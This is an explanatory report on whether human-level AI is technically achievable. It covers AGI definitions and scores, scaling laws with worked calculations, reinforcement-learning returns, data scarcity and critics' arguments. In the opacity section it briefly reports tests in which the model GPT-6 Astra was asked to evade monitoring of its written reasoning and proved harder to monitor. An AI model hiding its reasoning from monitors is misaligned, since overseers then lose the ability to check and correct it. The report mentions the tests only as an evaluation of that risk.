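# Technical barriers to human-level AI: learning methods, interpretability, compute and memory

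## What is human-level AI, and what could stand in its way?

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that matches a well-educated adult across the full range of cognitive tasks. Researchers have pursued the idea since the 1950s. The largest AI companies now pursue it mainly by training very large neural networks on text, images and sound, and then training them further by trial and reward. Critics of this approach raise three technical objections. The learning method may be wrong or incomplete, the resulting systems may be too opaque to trust, and the necessary computing power and memory may be out of reach. How serious each objection is depends on how these systems work and on what counts as human-level.

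### How a neural network works

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result goes to the next layer. These multipliers and constants are the network's parameters. Large language models have billions of them, some more than a trillion, and programmers don't choose their values.

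Training sets the parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the first stage for a language model, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next (a token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word). The training program measures the error, or loss, as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and the program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ ← θ − η·∂L/∂θ, where θ is a parameter, L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement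 learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the parameters so that the kinds of attempt that earned a reward become more likely.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. An operation called attention then mixes information between positions. The model computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted values to the current vector. The vector for "her" can therefore take on information from a name twenty words back. Another block of units then processes each vector separately, and both steps repeat through dozens of layers. The model uses the final vector to compute the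 probabilities for the next token.

Inference is running the trained model to produce output. The software picks one token based on the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The parameters do not ordinarily change during inference. Whatever a user tells the model is held in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and is lost when the session ends unless the surrounding software saves it.

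Four quantities describe the computing resources that AI systems need. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Memory capacity is how much data, mainly parameters and intermediate results, the chips can hold ready for use. Memory bandwidth is how fast data moves between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units. It often determines the speed of inference, because producing a token requires fetching the parameters from memory.

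### Definitions by output and by ability

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *Welcome to the AGI era*). This definition is attractive because most people care about AI's effect on work, but economic value is not a cognitive property. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a system can displace workers because of cost and scale without matching human cognition. It can also match human cognition in areas that have no labour market.

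The main definition by ability comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), written by 33 researchers led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They take the well-educated adult as their standard and explicitly exclude economic output, noting that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

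To make the standard measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues borrow from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on test results. One standard list in that tradition has sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Each of the ten domains they define counts for a tenth of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

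| Domain | What the tasks test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to understanding long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
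| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

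Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that separate the two models. The models scored the same on storage, retrieval and speed. Both scored zero on storage, where the tasks are easy for a person, such as recalling the grocery list, summarising the ending of a novel draft that the user shared yesterday, or still applying a formatting rule from earlier in the week.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the total score. Equal weighting is one choice among many, the examples are all in English, and people must grade much of the work by hand. They also warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the full profile of scores alongside the total.

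Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns that warning into the main objection. An ordinary average allows brilliance in one domain to pay for total failure in another, whereas human abilities depend on one another: reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs durable storage. Fourati therefore uses a whole family of averages,

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p),

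where the s are the domain scores and p controls how far strength may offset weakness. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls through 0 (the geometric mean) to −1 (the harmonic mean), the lowest scores increasingly dominate. Averaged over the range from −1 to 1, GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58%, the figure Fourati uses for it, to 24%.

This correction seems to go in the right direction, but the 24% is less reliable than it looks. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth and gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Replacing them with one per cent instead would give about 39% for the same profile.

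Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the weights for a different reason. The paper argues that slowness and a failure to retain anything should not count equally, because a slow system can still learn but one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. Oddly, Reynolds's illustrative alternative weights do not reflect this argument. They give memory storage only 7% and mathematics 13%, and would raise GPT-5's score to about 64%. More usefully, Reynolds wants testers to teach a system something, wait, and test it again without the earlier conversation in its context window, because a score that collapses after a day reflects only a temporary ability.

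Nobody seems to have published an AGI Score for a model newer than GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November 2026 *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on their table.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

That gap matters because, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. This was not a formal declaration. When asked whether OpenAI was making one, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had given it legal weight) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler (2026),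 *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The body of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes large claims for the model but does not call it AGI.

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales and Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney were unconvinced, Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports. Walsh expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Johnson questioned the definitions of AGI. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with which tools.

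Much of this disagreement is about how to define AGI. Aguilera Briones tested a strong version of the claim that AGI has arrived against five kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. In this version, current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many individual tasks. The claim held only where success on a chosen set of tasks was enough. It failed where the definition requires the full psychological profile, a high level on Google DeepMind's AGI scale, or efficient learning of new skills. Under the economic definition, there was too little evidence of how much labour the systems could replace to decide either way.

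One of those verdicts quickly became dated. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of its hidden puzzles. On a newer and harder set, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels, ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation still declines to call Astra AGI because the puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Under this learning-efficiency definition, the answer was once a plain "no" and is now disputed, because the test may be too narrow.

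The claim of September 2026 remains unproven by the standard of the well-educated adult. To prove it, someone would have to test Astra in all ten domains, most importantly memory storage. OpenAI offers an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier ones, but Reynolds and others would dispute whether saved notes amount to learning.

### Barriers to building and barriers to relying

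The objection to the method is that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, lacks something that no amount of scale will supply. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) grades such gaps by whether they need routine engineering, a breakthrough of the size that produced the first reasoning models in 2024, or a change of paradigm as large as the arrival of the pretrained transformer. It puts nearly everything GPT-5 lacked in the routine class and memory storage in the breakthrough class, and identifies nothing that clearly requires a new paradigm. Adam Khoja, who also co-authored the AGI definition, gave a 50% chance that an AI would score above 95% on it by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and later expressed more confidence in that forecast. These judgements come from people close to the framework, but they are specific enough to be tested.

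Opacity is a different sort of obstacle. Training sets a model's parameters, so a developer can have all of them and still be unable to explain an answer. This did not stop OpenAI from building Astra, but it affects whether anyone has good reason to rely on the model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another co-author of the AGI definition, called Astra impressive on the day of its release, but complained that without knowing how it works one can be less sure what it can do and what risks it brings (Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. This problem could remain even if a system matched an educated adult in all ten domains, and solving it might still leave a system too weak to matter.

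Shortages of computing power and memory are mostly obstacles to building human-level AI, and each could be a hard limit or a cost. A hard limit remains however much anyone spends, whereas money, time or better engineering can overcome a cost, though a project may still stop if nobody will pay. Axios reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 AI chips, which is a cost. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, the figure ARC Prize uses in its comparison. Physics therefore permits general intelligence with little energy, so any hard limit must lie in today's chips and algorithms.

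The barriers also trade off against each other. Current models do not store new experience in their parameters, so developers feed them ever longer contexts, such as whole codebases, which take more computation and memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this inefficient and expensive, and argue that it fails for tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

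## What does more training compute buy?

Whether computing power is a hard limit on AI or merely an expense depends on how much ability each extra unit adds. Researchers can predict fairly well how far more compute will reduce a model's prediction error, but they know much less about how that reduction improves its abilities.

### The scaling law and its corrections

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data and its training compute. The best-known form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

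L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because real text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. Both shrink as N and D grow, but neither reaches zero. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to many training runs.

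Training compute is roughly C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by counting operations. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Backpropagation takes about twice as many, or 4N, so each training token takes about 6N in total. The formula ignores attention's comparisons between tokens, which were a small share of the work at the 1,024-token contexts used then but are a larger share in long contexts.

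For a fixed compute budget C, a developer must trade off a bigger network against more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending ten times the compute on a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced this advice partly to a flaw in the experiments. Training programs reduce the step size during a run, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run. A model measured partway through such a schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, which distorted the comparison between small and large amounts of text. After more than 400 runs with matched schedules, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To check, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained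 with the same compute.

However, the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published graph and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early because Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors instead of summing them, and the original paper had also rounded one exponent enough to bias its predictions. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with the Hoffmann team's other two methods.

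That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train small models on far more text than this, because small models are cheaper to run.

### A worked example

With the refitted constants, the formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

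Chinchilla's training compute was 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The table shows the effect of multiplying that compute by ten and by a hundred, with the increase split evenly between model size and data.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
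| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053, which is less than 3%, and the second lowers it by 0.035. Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor, so halving the gap takes about fifty times the compute. The estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03, more than half the reduction from the first tenfold increase.

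Loss is an average per token on a logarithmic scale, so a fall of 0.053 means that the model gives the correct next token about 5% more probability on average. These gains multiply along a text, making a passage of 100 tokens nearly 200 times more probable. The gain is probably uneven, because most tokens are easy to predict (the rest of a common phrase, a closing bracket) and a few depend on knowing a fact or getting a calculation right. If the whole improvement fell on one token in fifty, the model would give each of those tokens about fourteen times its former probability.

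### From prediction error to ability

OpenAI's own figures show how much can change within a narrow range of loss. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of the company's models after pretraining. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In terms of probability, the typical value for the correct token rose from 37% to 47% between the first of these models and the last. (OpenAI measures these losses on its private code, so nobody can compare them with the 1.97 above.)

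OpenAI also trained its later models much more heavily by reinforcement learning, so the mathematics can't be credited to the lower loss alone. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the scaling work of 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki by comparing GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The two have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904. On Anthropic's internal index of capability, they score 127 and 142.5 respectively, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

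Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the same gap in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equal pretraining loss, capability rose over time about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. A scaling law would therefore have failed to predict roughly half of the recent progress in open-weight models. Ivanov doubts that this figure applies directly to the largest companies' closed models.

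Skills sometimes seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, partly because of how people score the tests. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time succeeds on about 1% of questions. At 95% per token it succeeds on 36%, and at 99% on 82%. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) found that over 92% of the reported jumps on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both of them all-or-nothing or close to it. With measures that give partial credit, many of the jumps became gradual improvements.

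This makes jumps easier to explain. It also means that the shape of a curve on a single test is poor evidence about whether general ability is improving faster or levelling off. The jumps still matter, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to a user. A single false step invalidates a proof, and a single wrong line may stop a program from running.

The loss curves can also predict poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted models of up to 16 billion parameters, so every row in the table above is an extrapolation. They also noticed a slight bend at the largest budgets. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on newer sets of training runs. On one set, the formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) similarly say that scaling laws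 have predicted well over limited ranges, and that simple ones sometimes fail.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Since 2024, developers have put much of their additional compute to two other uses, reinforcement learning and test-time compute. With test-time compute, the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produces many answers and picks one.

The most careful published study of the first is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) training models, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate on problems held back from training:

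R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. With B = 1, a run using ten times C_mid gets 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted its course up to 100,000.

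The ceiling depended on the method. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings in long ones, so a plateau in one project may reflect its training method rather than a limit of reinforcement learning itself. A later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), found that an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute fit its runs about equally well. On one standard mathematics test, the fitted ceiling was 100%. Runs of that length evidently cannot show where the true ceiling lies.

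The philosopher Toby Ord makes the pessimistic case in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), which compares the slopes on OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the success rate on a competition mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute. A plausible reason is that pretraining yields an error signal for every token, whereas a reasoning attempt thousands of tokens long may yield a single reward. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gains less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

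Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because it started from almost nothing. If it accounts for 1% of the pretraining budget, raising it tenfold increases the total cost by about 9%. Once it equals the pretraining budget, raising it tenfold multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in 2025 and that its rivals were close. Ord roughly estimates that matching the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, which nobody could afford. Models would then improve mainly by producing longer answers, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

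The research group Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepted that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, but considered the factor of 10,000 poorly supported because Ord had read it off a few points on two charts. Better methods can also change the slope, as they did for Khatri and colleagues. The recurring cost has also been falling. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's price per token was higher, so the cost fell by less than the token count, roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold per year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small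 models trained to imitate larger ones.

Ord seems right that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve a model's abilities once it uses most of the training compute. The evidence for exactly how much compute a given improvement takes is much weaker, because it comes from one company's first attempts at a new technique.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

These exchange rates explain an episode that many people took as a sign that scaling had ended. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointed many users. GPT-5, released that August, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

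Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction mainly to better returns on spending after pretraining. Most developers had been spending about a hundred times as much on pretraining as on all later training. With new reasoning techniques in the later stage, a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training with the new techniques matched what had previously taken $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, more problems to train on and more time, while it was losing customers to competitors.

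Chips were also scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) estimates that training a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP and occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve users and run experiments.

GPT-4.5 was not clearly a failure of scaling. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow estimated how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, using eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters that Meta had released within eight months. GPT-4.5 was on that trend or above it. It improved about as much as would be expected from ten times GPT-4's compute, but reasoning models offered larger gains for less money.

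Pretraining then recovered. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) concludes from the data that *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, not compute, so the acceleration may owe as much to better algorithms and data as to bigger runs. Either way, it undermines one of Ord's premises from 2025, that pretraining had stalled and left little else to scale.

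### Will developers run out of text?

The formula requires D to grow along with N, but the supply of human writing is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate adjusts for quality and for the value of training on the same text more than once. The paper projected that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

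At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which takes 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the rule C = 6ND. Epoch AI put the largest known training run as of mid-2026, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching the limit would therefore take about fifty times as much compute, or two and a half years of growth at the recent fivefold annual rate. Developers who train small models on extra text to make them cheap to run would reach it sooner.

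Running out of text would not stop progress immediately. With D fixed at 300 trillion, the data penalty in the refitted formula is only about 0.011, and a developer could still reduce the size penalty by building larger models. But this estimate extrapolates to 600 times the largest dataset in the original fit, and it applies to average text. Specialised knowledge that few people have written down is already scarce. The shortage also depends on how models learn, since people learn to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of this amount of data.

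The obvious remedy is to let models write the training text, but this fails when done naively. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. Any finite sample of output misses some rare words and facts, so the next model produces them even less often. Over several generations they vanish, while errors build up. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

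In that experiment, each generation's output replaced the human text, which no sensible developer would do. Keeping even a tenth of the original data made the damage much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model with an exact solution, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. Keeping all earlier data limited the error to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, times its first value. Small language models behaved similarly.

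Synthetic data can do more than avoid collapse, but it adds ability only if something besides the model separates good output from bad. For example, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, produced 100 million training examples with a program that derives theorems by strict logical rules, which ensured that every example was correct. A language model trained only on these examples, working with the program, solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, whereas the best earlier system had solved 10.

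Reinforcement learning on checkable problems works on the same principle, because the model generates attempts and a checker selects which ones to reinforce. Genewein and colleagues expect that self-generated experience, in simulations and in the real world, could overcome a shortage of high-quality data fairly smoothly. That seems most likely in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked easily and reliably. Nobody has a comparable checker for historical judgement, or for advice whose results take years to appear, so human text remains the main source of training data there.

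### The argument that scaling has hit a wall

Some critics, including Shukla (2025) in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, conclude from diminishing returns that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI. Shukla plots training compute against scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and treats 90% as a stand-in for AGI. The fitted curve reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP and levels off near 95%. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3 at 10²⁶, and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷.

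A percentage score has to flatten as it approaches its maximum, however much the model improves. This happened with MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The best score rose from 43.9% with GPT-3 to 86.4% with GPT-4, then only to 90.2% with GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. An index that combines many tests of differing difficulty avoids this problem, because the harder tests can still measure progress after models approach the maximum on the easier ones. On such an index, the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

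Shukla's curve has problems of its own. It uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula that number is the exponent for parameters. When a developer splits compute between size and data, the refitted constants give an exponent of about 0.18. The larger value makes the reducible loss fall by 54% with every tenfold increase in compute instead of 34%, so the curve uses up its room for improvement in about half as many steps. (The correction does not make scaling cheap. Each step buys less, but the steps continue for longer.)

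The curve is also based on just two models, Llama 3 70B at 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at 10²⁵. Meta trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, six times Shukla's figure. With that correction, the two points are less than a factor of two apart, too close to support a forecast over several powers of ten. A score of 90% on MMLU-Pro is also a poor proxy for AGI. Shukla's graph shows Claude Opus 4 close to that score in 2025, but in the same year GPT-5 scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain definition of AGI and zero on storing new memories.

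The scaling law has always implied diminishing returns, since each further cut in loss takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before. The published curves neither show nor rule out a limit at the present scale. They also don't account for abilities, such as lasting memory, that a model's training never gives it.

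## Can current deep learning methods reach general intelligence?

Deep learning's most persistent critics think the method lacks something that more compute will never supply. They object to some version of today's standard recipe, in which developers pretrain a transformer on human text, train it further with reinforcement learning, freeze its parameters, and let it reason at length and use tools when it answers. Most of the critics' five main arguments date from when the recipe was simpler, and results from 2026 have greatly weakened some of them and barely affected others.

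### Interpolation

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well between their training examples and badly beyond them. *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) contains a tiny demonstration. Marcus trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it typically answered 1110. A person would infer the rule "copy every digit", but the network could not learn that the rule covered the last digit. Backpropagation changes a weight w in proportion to the signal x that passes through it:

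∂L/∂w = δ·x

Here δ is the error at the unit that receives the signal. The last digit was 0 in every training example, so x was 0, the gradient was 0, and the weight stayed at its random starting value.

Transformers avoid this failure because they apply the same parameters at every position, so a copying rule learned at one position also works at the others. But a version of GPT-3 failed in a similar way. When Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) asked it to repeat the string in their title, *SolidGoldMagikarp*, it output "distribute". The string had its own token, but it probably appeared so rarely in the training text that the model never learned what to do with it.

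François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles and co-founded ARC Prize, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills from limited experience. Each of the original puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). GPT-4o, a large model without long reasoning, scored about 5%.

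In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% within the test's cost limit and 88% with far more computation. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks but denied that it was AGI. He suggested that a reasoning model searches through possible chains of thought for one that fits the puzzle, whereas earlier models mostly retrieved and applied stored patterns. If he is right, the interpolation argument is still fair for networks that answer immediately but much weaker for those that can try out hypotheses. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 98.5% on the original puzzles and 95.0% on their harder successor, according to OpenAI.

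### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, put a different argument on a much-shared slide in 2023. Suppose each token that a language model writes has a probability e of taking the answer away from every correct continuation. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, a 100-token answer has about a 37% chance of containing no errors. For a 1,000-token answer, the chance falls to about 0.004%. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

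The algebra is right, but it applies only if every error is fatal and the model never goes back. If the model repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, the formula becomes (1 − e(1 − r))^n, and the success rate is much higher at the same 1% error rate.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
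| 90% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With self-correction, the chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but more slowly. It reaches 37% after about 1/(e(1 − r)) steps, where e is the error rate per step and r is the fraction of errors repaired, so a tenfold cut in unrepaired errors allows tasks ten times as long. A reliable check on the finished answer helps even more. If one attempt succeeds 37% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 99% of the time, but the user needs the check to reliably identify a correct answer.

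Models can learn to repair their own errors. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that began to stop and re-examine its steps during reinforcement learning, although training rewarded little except the final answer. Genewein and colleagues mention a much longer task, a 2026 AI-driven project that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At ten tokens a line, that is five million tokens, too many to get right at any plausible error rate unless mistakes are repaired. A compiler and a set of tests catch many of the mistakes in this kind of work.

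### Models of the world

LeCun's other objection is harder to settle. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argues that an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. People plan by imagining outcomes, and infants learn from sight and touch that unsupported objects fall, long before they can read. LeCun doubts that a system can learn a world model by predicting words. He would train systems on video and other sensory data to predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every detail.

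A network can predict well with a poor world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi directions in New York. The best model gave valid routes almost every time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its answers contained impossible streets. When they closed 1% of the real streets, the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. It had learned which turns usually follow which, rather than a map it could use for detours.

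Astra's results on the newest ARC puzzles are evidence against LeCun's argument. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules, with its own shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. In a separate trial where it could run code, Astra wrote a small program for a maze game, added rules for guards and moving patrols as it met them, and compared the program's predictions with what happened on screen. The program is a world model in LeCun's sense, though of a very simple world. It remains unclear whether the same method would work for crumpled cloth or a crowded kitchen, and LeCun's argument is still strongest for physical settings like these.

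### Learning from human text

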